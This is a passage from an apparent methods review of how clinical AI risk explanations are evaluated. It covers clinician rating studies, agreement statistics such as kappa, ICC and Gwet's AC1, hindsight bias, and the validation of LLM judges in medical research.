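Most checks of an explanation depend on clinicians' judgment at some stage, whether clinicians approve the criteria, rate the explanations or review a sample of automatic verdicts. How far an assessor can trust that judgment depends on how the study collects it.

### Choices in a rating study

Which errors raters can notice depends on their training and the material they are given. A cardiologist can check a claim about a heart tracing that a medical writer would have to accept. Raters also need the patient's record to catch errors such as the false history of thrombosis in the invented case.

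The choice of rating scale matters because some raters score more harshly than others. In *TT-XAI* (2025), three specialists used a scale of 1 to 5 to score explanations that an LLM had written from clinical notes. Their mean scores were 2.73, 1.55 and 3.45 for one set of explanations, and 3.11, 3.00 and 3.33 for a second set, written with the help of extracted keywords. The average was 0.57 higher for the second set, mostly because of the second specialist's scores, and the third specialist scored that set slightly lower. Asking raters to choose between two explanations avoids differences in severity because each rater compares the explanations with each other instead of with a private standard.

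If only one person rates each explanation, a study can't measure agreement, and nobody can tell whether a low rating reflects a bad explanation or a harsh rater. Having everyone rate everything limits how many cases the study can cover. As a compromise, *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a study of AI-written case reports, had five experts each review six of ten cases, so that every case had three independent reviews.

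### Explanations of death and readmission

In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models and conventional methods predict death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. They used records from a Boston hospital, either tables of measurements or discharge summaries. For the rating study, they drew 25 random cases for each combination of outcome and record type, 100 in all, and took the explanations from the LLM that had predicted best in each setting.

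Five clinicians in internal and critical care medicine rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on three scales. "Accuracy and safety" covers clinical soundness, agreement with the record and unsafe statements. "Reasoning and completeness" covers whether the explanation identifies the main risk factors and connects them logically to the prediction. "Clarity and utility" covers whether it would help a clinician decide. None of the scales measures whether research supports a claim, so an invented statistic might not lower a rating if it sounded reasonable.

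The table gives the mean scores, with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, in brackets.

| Prediction and type of record | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, tables | 3.41 (0.79) | 4.14 (0.26) | 4.03 (0.57) |
| Readmission, tables | 3.60 (0.41) | 4.30 (0.67) | 4.05 (0.35) |
| Death, discharge summaries | 4.30 (0.59) | 4.60 (0.37) | 4.65 (0.43) |
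| Readmission, discharge summaries | 2.80 (0.72) | 3.93 (0.55) | 3.13 (0.66) |

Accuracy and safety had the lowest mean score in all four settings. Explanations of deaths "predicted" from discharge summaries scored highest, but doctors write these summaries after the outcome. Zhu and colleagues deleted words such as "deceased", but the rest of a summary can still reveal how the stay ended. They describe this task as classifying documents rather than predicting events. Predicting readmission from the same kind of document is a real forecast, and explanations of those predictions scored only 2.80 for accuracy and safety.

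The kappa values are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how the ratings overlapped. Each clinician rated 20 cases, five from each setting, which makes 100 ratings for 100 cases. If every case was rated, each had only one rating, but calculating kappa requires at least two ratings of the same case. The reported mean of 3.41 doesn't fit this design either, because 25 whole-number ratings per setting can only average to a multiple of 0.04. Either the clinicians gave a different number of ratings, or the researchers first averaged several ratings for some cases.

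Standard Fleiss' kappa also treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, the same as ratings of 1 and 5. The lowest kappa, 0.26, was for a scale on which most ratings were close to 4, so those clinicians may have differed by only one point.

### Errors in false alarms and correct predictions

The clinicians also ticked errors on a checklist. Converted from percentages to numbers of cases, the results were:

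| Error | Correct alarms (15) | Correct all-clears (24) | False alarms (60) | Missed cases (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the record or invents facts | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Leaves out key information | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Flawed logic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Irrelevant information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inappropriate confidence | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Invented or contradicted facts appeared in the explanations for 28.3% of the 60 false alarms and for none of the 39 correct predictions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that factual errors cause false alarms, because the model cites a wrong value or a disease the patient doesn't have and uses it to justify a high risk. But the clinicians marked at most 27 errors across the false alarms, so at least 33 of those explanations had none of the listed errors.

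The paper also concludes that missed cases typically involve flawed reasoning, in which the model finds the right risk factors but underestimates their combined weight. However, the sample contained only one missed case, so the study provides almost no evidence about the errors that would probably worry a hospital most. This happened because the cases were sampled at random, and drawing a fixed number for each type of result would have avoided it.

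### Hindsight when raters know the outcome

The clinicians saw the true outcome next to each explanation, so they knew that 61 of the 100 predictions were wrong. They may have searched those explanations harder for errors or judged the others more leniently. *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026) has the same weakness, because its eight speech-language pathologists saw each person's diagnosis before stating how far they agreed with the LLM's explanation.

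*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment in Rotterdam, shows how large the effect of hindsight can be. In it, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners (GPs) marked the reasoning in six written cases, each with two versions that differed only in the ending. In one case, a trainee treats breathlessness as pneumonia without considering a clot in the lung. Depending on the version, the patient recovers on antibiotics or gets worse because there was a clot.

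Supervisors gave a mean mark of 6.26 out of 10 after a good ending and 5.25 after a bad one. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so a bad ending lowered the average from a pass to a fail. Supervisors also wrote about 30% more negative comments after a bad ending. When they marked each case again after writing their comments, the gap stayed the same. According to van Sassen and colleagues, earlier research found that warning reviewers about the bias doesn't work.

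Hindsight may affect ratings less when the quality of care is clear. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, 191 doctors, mostly emergency physicians, rated care in four cases. A bad outcome lowered their ratings in three cases but made no difference in the fourth, where the researchers had designed the care to be excellent.

Both experiments concern care by doctors, so the size of hindsight's effect on ratings of AI explanations is unknown. Hindsight probably doesn't account for all the factual errors that clinicians found in the false alarms. In an earlier study that van Sassen and colleagues cite, doctors found twice as many errors in identical reasoning when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. If factual errors were equally common in all the explanations and hindsight doubled the number that clinicians noticed, they should have found about five or six in the explanations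 for the 39 correct predictions, but they found none. Part of this gap could also be because the correct and incorrect predictions may have come from different settings.

A study can avoid hindsight bias by having clinicians rate each explanation and lock the rating before they see the patient's outcome. If they then rate it again, the difference between the two ratings measures the effect of hindsight.

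### Heart tracings: two reviewers who mostly agreed

In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find heart attacks in 928 electrocardiogram images from a hospital in Pakistan, name the abnormal leads (the separate views of the heart in the tracing) and describe the changes. An emergency physician and a cardiologist, each with more than ten years of experience, independently rated a sample of the explanations and then resolved their disagreements.

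| Result after discussion | GPT-4o (40 explanations) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (37 explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 32.4% |
| Partially correct | 37.5% | 13.5% |
| Completely incorrect | 57.5% | 54.1% |

Before discussion, the two reviewers gave the same rating to 35 of the 40 GPT-4o explanations and 34 of the 37 Gemini explanations. The paper reports a weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement, of 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for Gemini. The Gemini figure looks too low, because even if all three disagreements were between "correct" and "completely incorrect", the usual weights would give about 0.8.

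Agreement was probably high because the reviewers could check each statement against the ECG tracing, for example by looking at whether the ST segment was raised in a certain lead. The explanations also ranged from correct to completely wrong, and raters agree more easily about large differences.

The percentages don't describe the models' usual output, because Lee and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of correct alarms, correct all-clears, false alarms and missed cases. GPT-4o was right on half of the sampled images, compared with 66% of all the images. Gemini was right on 54% of the sample and 30% of all the images. If wrong predictions tend to have worse explanations, the sample understates the quality of GPT-4o's explanations and overstates the quality of Gemini's. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes ECG Buddy, the specialised tool that outperformed both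 models, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Patient notes: high marks and a low ICC

*Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026) tested an app that rewrites doctors' notes for patients. The app doesn't predict risk, but the study had unusually many raters for each text. Fifteen reviewers, including four medical writers, two GPs and two medical specialists, rated the same ten texts against the original notes. The notes were synthetic, and nobody independently verified the reviewers' credentials.

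The mean score for medical accuracy was 4.49 out of 5, and the other four scales averaged between 4.37 and 4.53. In 131 of 150 ratings, the reviewers said the text contained nothing unsafe or misleading. Pairs of reviewers gave the same safety verdict 78.1% of the time, but the intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) for the five scales were low. Lamb attributes this to the texts all scoring well, which left little variation between them.

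In an invented example, two clinicians each rate 20 good explanations from 1 to 5. Each gives one explanation a 4 and the rest a 5, but the first clinician gives the 4 to explanation 3 and the second gives it to explanation 7. They give the same rating to 18 of the 20 explanations, or 90%.

Each clinician gives 95% of the explanations a 5 and the other 5% a 4, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. That is slightly more than the observed agreement of 0.90, so kappa is −0.05. The ICC is also just below zero, because the marks vary only on the two explanations where the clinicians disagree.

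If ten poor explanations that both clinicians rate 2 replaced ten that both rated 5, the clinicians would still agree on 18 of 20 and disagree about explanations 3 and 7.

| Statistic | 20 good explanations | 10 good and 10 poor |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.82 |
| ICC | −0.06 | 0.98 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The second set contains a difference that both clinicians can see, but the clinicians haven't become more consistent. Statisticians call the first result the kappa paradox. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports it in real data on dogs' eyes. Two examiners judging fitness for breeding agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When the researchers rearranged the data so that about half the eyes passed, with the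 same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

Gwet's AC1 stays high in both columns because its estimate of chance agreement falls as the marks become more one-sided. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes AC1 as more robust than kappa for this reason. Lamb reports an AC1 of 0.72 for the safety verdicts, but Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the published figures, is only 0.01. The reviewers flagged a concern in 12.7% of ratings, and two people who flagged texts at random at that rate would agree 77.9% of the time, almost as often as the observed 78.1%. AC1 puts chance agreement at 22.1%, so the same observed agreement gives the much higher value of 0.72.

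Both statistics are correct, but they measure different things. The reviewers agreed that most of the texts were safe, but not on which ones were unsafe. If one reviewer flagged a text, the chance that another had flagged it too was about 14%, barely more than the 12.7% chance of a reviewer flagging any given text. Five of the 15 reviewers flagged one explanation, which was written to reassure a carer about falls. But even if the reviewers had flagged texts at random, there would have been a roughly 30% chance of at least one of the ten texts getting five or more flags.

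Reviewers flagged nine of the ten texts at least once, so rejecting every flagged text would have excluded nearly all of them. A majority vote would have dismissed every flag. It is better to check what each reviewer objected to. Six of the 19 flags concerned general advice that wasn't in the original note, which anyone can verify by reading the note.

### Intensive-care data: agreement at chance level

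*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that breaks down a neural network's internal representation of 48 hours of intensive-care data into labelled concepts, such as worsening kidney injury. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote two explanations of each prediction, one from these concepts and one from the individual measurements that a standard attribution method ranked highest.

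Four specialists with at least ten years of experience compared the two explanations for each of 50 patients. Without knowing which method had produced which explanation, they first chose the one that better identified clinical concepts and the one that would be more useful in deciding what to do next. After locking these answers, they saw the analysis behind each explanation and judged which explanation followed its analysis more faithfully. They could also call a tie.

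| Specialist | Concepts: new method / standard / tie | Usefulness: new / standard / tie | Faithfulness: new / standard / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 / 8 / 4 | 24 / 5 / 21 | 3 / 2 / 45 |
| 2 | 30 / 20 / 0 | 22 / 22 / 6 | 21 / 29 / 0 |
| 3 | 30 / 3 / 17 | 23 / 15 / 12 | 14 / 13 / 23 |
| 4 | 36 / 9 / 5 | 25 / 10 / 15 | 6 / 3 / 41 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.04 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

On faithfulness, one specialist called 45 ties and another called none, so they had different ideas of what counts as a tie. Yeo and colleagues attribute the low kappa values partly to such differences and partly to real disagreement about borderline cases. As evidence, they report that when two specialists both picked a side on the concept question, they picked the same one 68% of the time.

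This is weaker support than it seems, because all four specialists usually picked the new method. Given how often each one picked it, chance alone would produce about 64% agreement. With ties removed, the specialists therefore showed very little agreement about individual patients beyond chance.

On the concept question, the specialists chose the new method 134 times and the standard one 40 times, with 26 ties. A developer can conclude that these specialists tended to prefer the new method's explanations, but can't use their votes to find the patients for whom the explanation is better. The preference may also come from the labels. When the researchers removed the labels and had an LLM judge the explanations on the same question, the new method's lead almost disappeared, at 24 to 23 with three ties.

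### What each statistic tells an assessor

| Statistic | What a high value means | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two raters usually give the same mark | High whenever nearly all marks are the same |
| Kappa | Raters put the same items in the same categories more often than chance | Near zero when almost every item belongs in one category |
| Gwet's AC1 | A second rater would probably give the same verdict | High even if raters never flag the same items |
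| ICC | Scores separate better explanations from worse ones | Low when the explanations are alike, high when the sample is very mixed |

An assessor can use percentage agreement or AC1, along with the marks, to judge whether explanations are generally acceptable, but needs a good kappa or ICC to rank them or pick out the unsafe ones. A low kappa or ICC can result from similar explanations or inconsistent raters, and the spread of the marks helps to tell these causes apart. In the time-series study, the specialists used all three answers and still agreed at about chance level, so a lack of variety in their answers can't fully account for the low agreement.

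Measuring agreement separately for each category is also useful. For the dogs' left eyes, agreement was 94% for passes but 22% for failures. A safety flag on an explanation is equivalent to a failure, and is often the most important verdict.

No measure of agreement shows that the raters are right. Kowalska and colleagues point out that two examiners can misread a guideline in the same way and agree perfectly. Shao and colleagues' three doctors could also have shared a wrong belief about a risk factor, even if the paper had reported a high kappa.

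### What blinding, training and matching can repair

Hiding the outcome from raters prevents hindsight bias, and hiding the source of an explanation prevents bias toward a method or company, but neither makes raters more consistent. For the first two questions in the time-series study, the specialists didn't know which method they were judging, and their agreement was still low, with kappa values of 0.04 and 0.18.

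Training can correct differences in severity and in the use of ties. Raters can mark a few explanations together, discuss where they differ and agree on what separates a 3 from a 4. The two GPs who classified the supervisors' comments for Van Sassen and colleagues trained this way. They practised together on three supervisors' comments, then worked independently on ten more and reached kappas of 0.52 to 0.74. They met again before dividing up the rest.

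How much training helps depends on how much of the disagreement comes from some raters being stricter than others. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met written criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion being applied accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Strictness probably matters more on a five-point scale, as in *TT-XAI*, than for yes-or-no verdicts like these.

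Having specialists rate cases in their own field makes sense when the claims are technical, as they are for heart tracings. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician rated, so they could easily have missed an effect. Even if physicians did agree more within their specialty, that wouldn't show whether they catch more errors there.

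Giving raters fuller information about the case looks more promising. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the question was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain. This is a reason to give raters of risk explanations the whole patient record and a precise statement of what the model predicts and over what period. Doing so won't remove most of the disagreement, because these differences in uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

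Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual raters being inconsistent. In one study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsies a second time repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data rated the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the 81.8% comes from such inconsistency and how much from lasting differences of opinion. Researchers can find out by showing each clinician a few explanations again some weeks later. If clinicians contradict their first ratings, averaging more ratings will help. If they repeat their first ratings and still differ from each other, researchers should report the different opinions separately, because an average would hide them.

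## Language models as judges of medical explanations

Rating explanations by hand is slow and expensive. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) report in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* that they paid clinicians in Rwanda about $9.17 per response evaluated, while the most expensive LLM in the study cost about 12 cents per response. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, which is an LLM that marks another model's output. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, of which 7 were from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Qwen3-30B, which gave most of RCA's marks, and GPT-5-mini, which applied the T-FIX criteria, are both LLM judges.

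### How a judge is set up

The judge's prompt contains the explanation, the patient's data, a rubric and sometimes an expert's reference answer. The judge returns a score for each criterion, usually with a short justification, in a fixed format that a program can read. Williams and colleagues' prompt contained eleven criteria, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore the length of the response.

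The errors a judge can catch depend on what it is given. A judge that receives the invented explanation of the 61-year-old man's risk without his record can't detect that he had no previous thrombosis. If it has no research to consult, it must rely on its training to decide whether a raised D-dimer "triples" the risk. Only six of the 134 studies in the review gave the judge documents retrieved for the purpose, such as guidelines or parts of the patient's record.

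A judge can score a text, pass or fail it, or choose the better of two. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer et al., 2026) tested six open-weight models in all three formats on texts from a German university hospital. No set-up was reliable in all three. When the researchers swapped the order of two discharge summaries, the models changed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases. Detailed rules for each criterion made single-text scores less accurate for every model, while examples of scored texts made them significantly more accurate for three.

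Li and colleagues list several ways in which language models fail as judges. The models may invent facts, or give unduly high scores to the first answer in a pair, longer responses, fluent but weak reasoning, or the output of related models. They may also miss the same errors as the model they are marking. Researchers can reduce some of these effects by randomising the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote each text, controlling for length and repeating the judgment.

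To validate a judge, researchers have clinicians rate some of the same texts and compare the two sets of ratings, using kappa for categories and an ICC or a correlation for scores. Getting consistent ratings from a judge on repeated runs is not enough to validate it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

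### Intensive-care reports and an ICC of 0.979

Much of the evidence about LLM judges comes from other medical texts, but Yeh and colleagues validated their LLM judge on explanations of the risk of death in intensive care. Their IMPACT scale has 25 items, each scored from 0 to 4. Six clinicians (intensivists, residents and nurses), working in panels of three, scored 90 of GPT-4o's reports, 30 from each of three prompts. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored every report three times.

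The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between Claude's average scores and the clinicians' average scores was 0.979, compared with 0.836 among the clinicians. Averaging raises the ICC, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Claude was a better rater than a clinician. If 0.836 describes single clinicians, the average of three would have an ICC of about 0.94.

The mix of prompts also raised the ICC, as it did among the clinicians. In a later, larger set of reports from the same three prompts, Claude's mean scores were 69.8, 77.6 and 89.8, with standard deviations of 1.8 to 2.7 within each prompt, so about 92% of the variation was between prompts.

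A judge could match Claude's ICC of about 0.98 without assessing any medical statements, if the clinicians' scores were spread like Claude's. It would only need to recognise which prompt had produced each report and give the average score for that prompt. Claude may well have done more than this, but we can't tell from the published ICC. A separate ICC for the 30 reports from each prompt would be a much harder test.

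A high ICC for total scores is also weak evidence that the judge catches errors. If a report lost all 4 points on one item because of a false statement, its total might fall from 90 to 86, a small drop compared with the 20-point gap between the best and worst prompts. Claude could miss the error, or mark down the wrong report, and its totals would still closely follow the clinicians'. To measure error detection directly, researchers need to give the judge reports with known errors and count how many it finds.

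### Longer answers and higher scores

Yeh and colleagues then had Claude score 360 reports from each of eight models. The table lists the models by average output length, in thousands of tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Output length | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9.4 | 96.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 4.4 | 93.4 |
| o3-mini | 4.0 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 90.4 |
| Grok-3 | 2.9 | 88.2 |
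| GPT-4o mini | 2.2 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 2.0 | 78.3 |
| Llama 4-17B | 1.5 | 78.0 |

The rank correlation between length and score is 0.93. Yeh and colleagues don't report this figure. It comes from ranking the eight models on both columns and squaring the differences in rank, which add up to 6:

Rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 6) / (8 × (8² − 1)) = 0.93

The correlation doesn't prove that Claude rewards length for its own sake. Longer reports may be better, since they have room for more risk factors, tests and treatments. The IMPACT scale also has a domain for comprehensiveness and gives 0 for missing content, so a clinician who followed it would tend to give longer reports higher scores too.

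Token counts may also include hidden reasoning, which the judge never sees. This could affect the three reasoning models, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120B and o3-mini. Yeh and colleagues suggest that o3-mini scored poorly because it writes short narratives, but its token count was the third highest, possibly because much of its output was reasoning. Without these three models, the other five rank in the same order by length and by score. But stronger models may write both longer and better reports, and eight averages can't show whether length itself raised the scores.

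Williams and colleagues provide better evidence because clinicians and LLMs marked responses from the same set of answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. For each standardised unit of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.20 for both the clinicians and GPT-5. The factor was 2.57 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. If the clinicians were right about how much better the longer answers were, Claude and Gemini gave those answers too much credit. Every LLM except GPT-5 was also too lenient on the criterion about irrelevant content, where padding should lose marks.

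Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, got a different result. Their benchmark tests whether models can use new findings about cancer treatments, for example that one drug combination works better than another. After controlling for whether a response was correct, they found no association between its length and the judges' scores, although they don't publish the figures.

The difference probably arises because the judges in MedKIT received the correct comparison of the two treatments and only had to decide whether the response agreed with it, so extra text was unlikely to affect the score. Explanations of clinical risk rarely have a single reference answer, and rubrics for them often cover completeness and usefulness. Assessors who use an LLM judge on such explanations should therefore expect a length effect until a test on their own rubric shows otherwise.

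### Agreement varies between criteria

Williams and colleagues compared five LLM judges with a consensus of clinicians on eleven criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. They counted a judge as equivalent on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average.

| Judge | Equivalent criteria, out of 11 | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
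| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher on 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient on 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |

This test is fairly easy because a judge can match the clinicians' average while disagreeing with them about individual responses, but the best judge still passed on fewer than half of the eleven criteria. Claude's average score across all the criteria was close to the clinicians', so reporting only that average would have made Claude look much more reliable than it was.

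All five LLM judges failed on demographic bias, giving nearly every response a perfect score. The clinicians found some bias, though they didn't always agree about it. The LLMs also agreed with each other more than with the clinicians. The average kappa was 0.53 between two LLMs, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between an LLM and a clinician. Agreement among several LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that clinicians would agree with them.

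In the German hospital study, the judge that Pakull and colleagues selected as the best match for scoring single texts tended to score accuracy too high and thoroughness too low. On summaries of clinical reports, the share of its accuracy scores that were above the experts' was 64 percentage points larger than the share that were below. The inflated accuracy scores are the more serious fault for assessing medical explanations, because a text with medical errors could still score well on accuracy.

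The same study measured how many major or critical errors each judge found in letters to cancer patients. The most sensitive set-up found 90% of the errors that experts had marked, but it also raised many false alarms. The least sensitive found 13%. A judge that misses one serious error in ten may still help decide which texts a clinician should read first, if somebody also checks a sample of the texts it passes.

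Some judges do much better on narrow tasks. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) describes a judge that sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four defined categories. It agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852) and was neither more lenient nor harsher than they were overall. This suggests that an LLM judge is more likely to work on separate, well-defined claims than on a broad quality such as conformity to EBM.

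*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from a review of earlier studies. In one, five open models judged answers to patients' questions. They averaged 98% accuracy on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 68% on whether it left something out. The 98% overstates the judges' ability, because serious faults were rare in the data and a judge that approved nearly every answer would also have scored well. The lower accuracy on omissions matters because an explanation of risk can mislead by leaving out evidence against its prediction.

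### Agreeing on the verdict for different reasons

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied omissions in detail. It tested Llama 3.3-70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B, and GPT-5 Mini as judges of chatbot answers to patients' questions. Each model used three types of rubric: a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on possible harm, and a checklist specific to the question.

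Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the judges rated the complete one higher between 49% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To find 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they had chosen answers at random.

When the judges and clinicians both rated an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapping omissions in 45.2% and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing list of symptoms and conditions that make exercise unsafe. A developer revising the answer from the judge's comments would have added the list but left out the warning.

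Including marked examples in the prompt helped the judges notice omissions but not assess how serious they were. On the three-point scale, when judges without examples wrongly called an answer complete, they showed no awareness of the clinician's concern in 77.0% of cases. With examples, this fell to 49.9%, but the share of these errors in which the judges noticed the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27.3 percentage points, offsetting the drop.

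One weakness of these results is that GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the reasons matched. Another is that DeLucia and colleagues lacked clinicians' verdicts on the answers in one of the two datasets, so they used GPT-4.1 to apply criteria that clinicians had written. In one test on that dataset, the judges used the same criteria and scored 85% to 93% on the measure where guessing gives 50%. DeLucia and colleagues excluded this result as circular because it mostly showed that LLMs apply the same checklist similarly. On the other dataset, where clinicians had marked the omissions themselves, no judge scored above 56%.

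### What a validation should contain

A validation should report agreement separately for each criterion and category. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three LLM judges assessed 95 simulated emergency consultations, mainly on whether the chatbot gave in to the patient's demands. The panel's kappa on that question was 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other. But the panel never used the category for avoiding the issue, which one physician used five times and the other ten times. If a rubric for risk explanations had a rarely used category for dangerous errors, an overall kappa could hide the same failure.

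*AI Consilium* uses physicians' ratings of 110 cases to calibrate its judge separately on each criterion. The same approach would suit an EBM rubric, with separate results for accuracy, strength of evidence and agreement with the patient's record.

The comparison should also show results for individual explanations, including how many of the explanations that clinicians flagged were also flagged by the judge. It helps to separate cases where clinicians agreed from those where they didn't. In MedKIT, two clinicians and GPT-4o each scored the same 100 responses from 1 to 5. Where the clinicians agreed, GPT-4o's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.31 points on one task and 0.43 on another. Where they disagreed, GPT-4o's scores differed from the mean of their two scores by an average of 1.82 and 1.32 points, respectively.

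The larger gap is partly a result of averaging the clinicians' scores. If one clinician gives a 1 and the other a 5, their average is 3, and a judge that matches either of them is 2 points off. Cases where clinicians agree are therefore the fairer test. Pakull and colleagues also recommend reporting results by level of agreement. In their study, the spread of the judges' scores differed most from that of the experts' scores when the experts were unanimous. However, their measure is strictest in those cases, and the average error was slightly smaller there.

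A judge should not come from the same model family as the model that wrote the explanation. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine LLMs mark short answers to German exam-style questions. The best LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, close to the 0.709 that a typical physician had with the consensus of the other nine.

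However, four of the five models that marked their own answers accepted more of them than judges from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The study doesn't adjust for each judge's general leniency, so part of this gap may come from models that accept too many answers regardless of which model wrote them. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports a strong self-preference in a newer model, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rankings of AI tools had an average correlation of −0.20 with clinical experts' rankings, compared with 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8.

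Yeh and colleagues followed this rule by using Claude to score eight models, none of them from Anthropic. But a judge from a different family can still prefer the way LLMs write. In the German hospital study, experts preferred discharge summaries written by people in 84.6% of comparisons, while the judge selected for that task did so in only 66.3%. All six models favoured the LLM-written summaries more than the experts did, including models that had not written them.

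Combining several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The best panel that Williams and colleagues built matched the clinicians on five criteria instead of four, and they had chosen its weights using the same clinicians' scores. In the German exam study, a panel of five models had almost exactly the same kappa as Gemini 3 Flash alone. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested judges from four companies on 50 responses, and all four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. These judges mostly erred in the same direction, so averaging their scores would do little to cancel out their errors.

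In the German exam study, physicians could decline to mark an answer if it was outside their expertise. The median physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The LLMs had the same option, but seven of the nine used it for at most 0.5% of answers, and Gemini 3 Flash never used it. Qwen3-4B, a small model, abstained more often, but less on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

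Adding "cannot judge" to the rubric is therefore not enough. Validation should also test whether the judge chooses that option for explanations that clinicians find hard to assess. The claim that a granulocyte-to-lymphocyte ratio above 1.8 raises the risk of a clot is a good test case, because a literature search neither confirmed nor refuted it. If the judge gives that claim a confident mark either way, a clinician should review the other marks it gave to claims about evidence.

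## Sound explanations of wrong predictions, and reasons the model did not use

An explanation can score well for conforming to medical knowledge even if the prediction is wrong, and it can list good reasons that the model did not use to make the prediction. Grading only the text of the explanation will not reveal either problem.

### Fifty false alarms and a mean EBM score of 8.71

Shao and colleagues publish the accuracy, F1 and MCC of each method but not how many clots it found or missed. For thrombosis, those three figures are enough to reconstruct the counts. The test set had 63 patients, one fifth of the 315. Qwen3-235B had an accuracy of 0.2063, an F1 of 0.138 and an MCC of 0.106 on this set.

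1. An accuracy of 0.2063 means 13 correct predictions and 50 errors.
2. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). With 50 errors, an F1 of 0.138 requires four true positives, which leaves nine true negatives.
3. The MCC is positive only if all 50 errors are of one kind. With 49 false alarms and one missed clot, it would already be negative.
4. The errors can't be 50 missed clots, because the whole dataset contains only 32 clots. They must be false alarms.

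The test set therefore had four patients with clots, and Qwen3-235B flagged all four and 50 of the 59 patients without clots. The same method gives the other rows of this table. CatBoost, like XGBoost, combines many small decision trees.

| Method | Clots found, out of 4 | False alarms, out of 59 | Correct, out of 63 | Mean EBM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4 | 50 | 13 | 8.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 51 | 11 | 8.30 |
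| CatBoost, explained by Qwen3-235B | 2 | 14 | 47 | 7.31 |
| RCA with Qwen2.5 | 2 | 12 | 49 | 8.47 |
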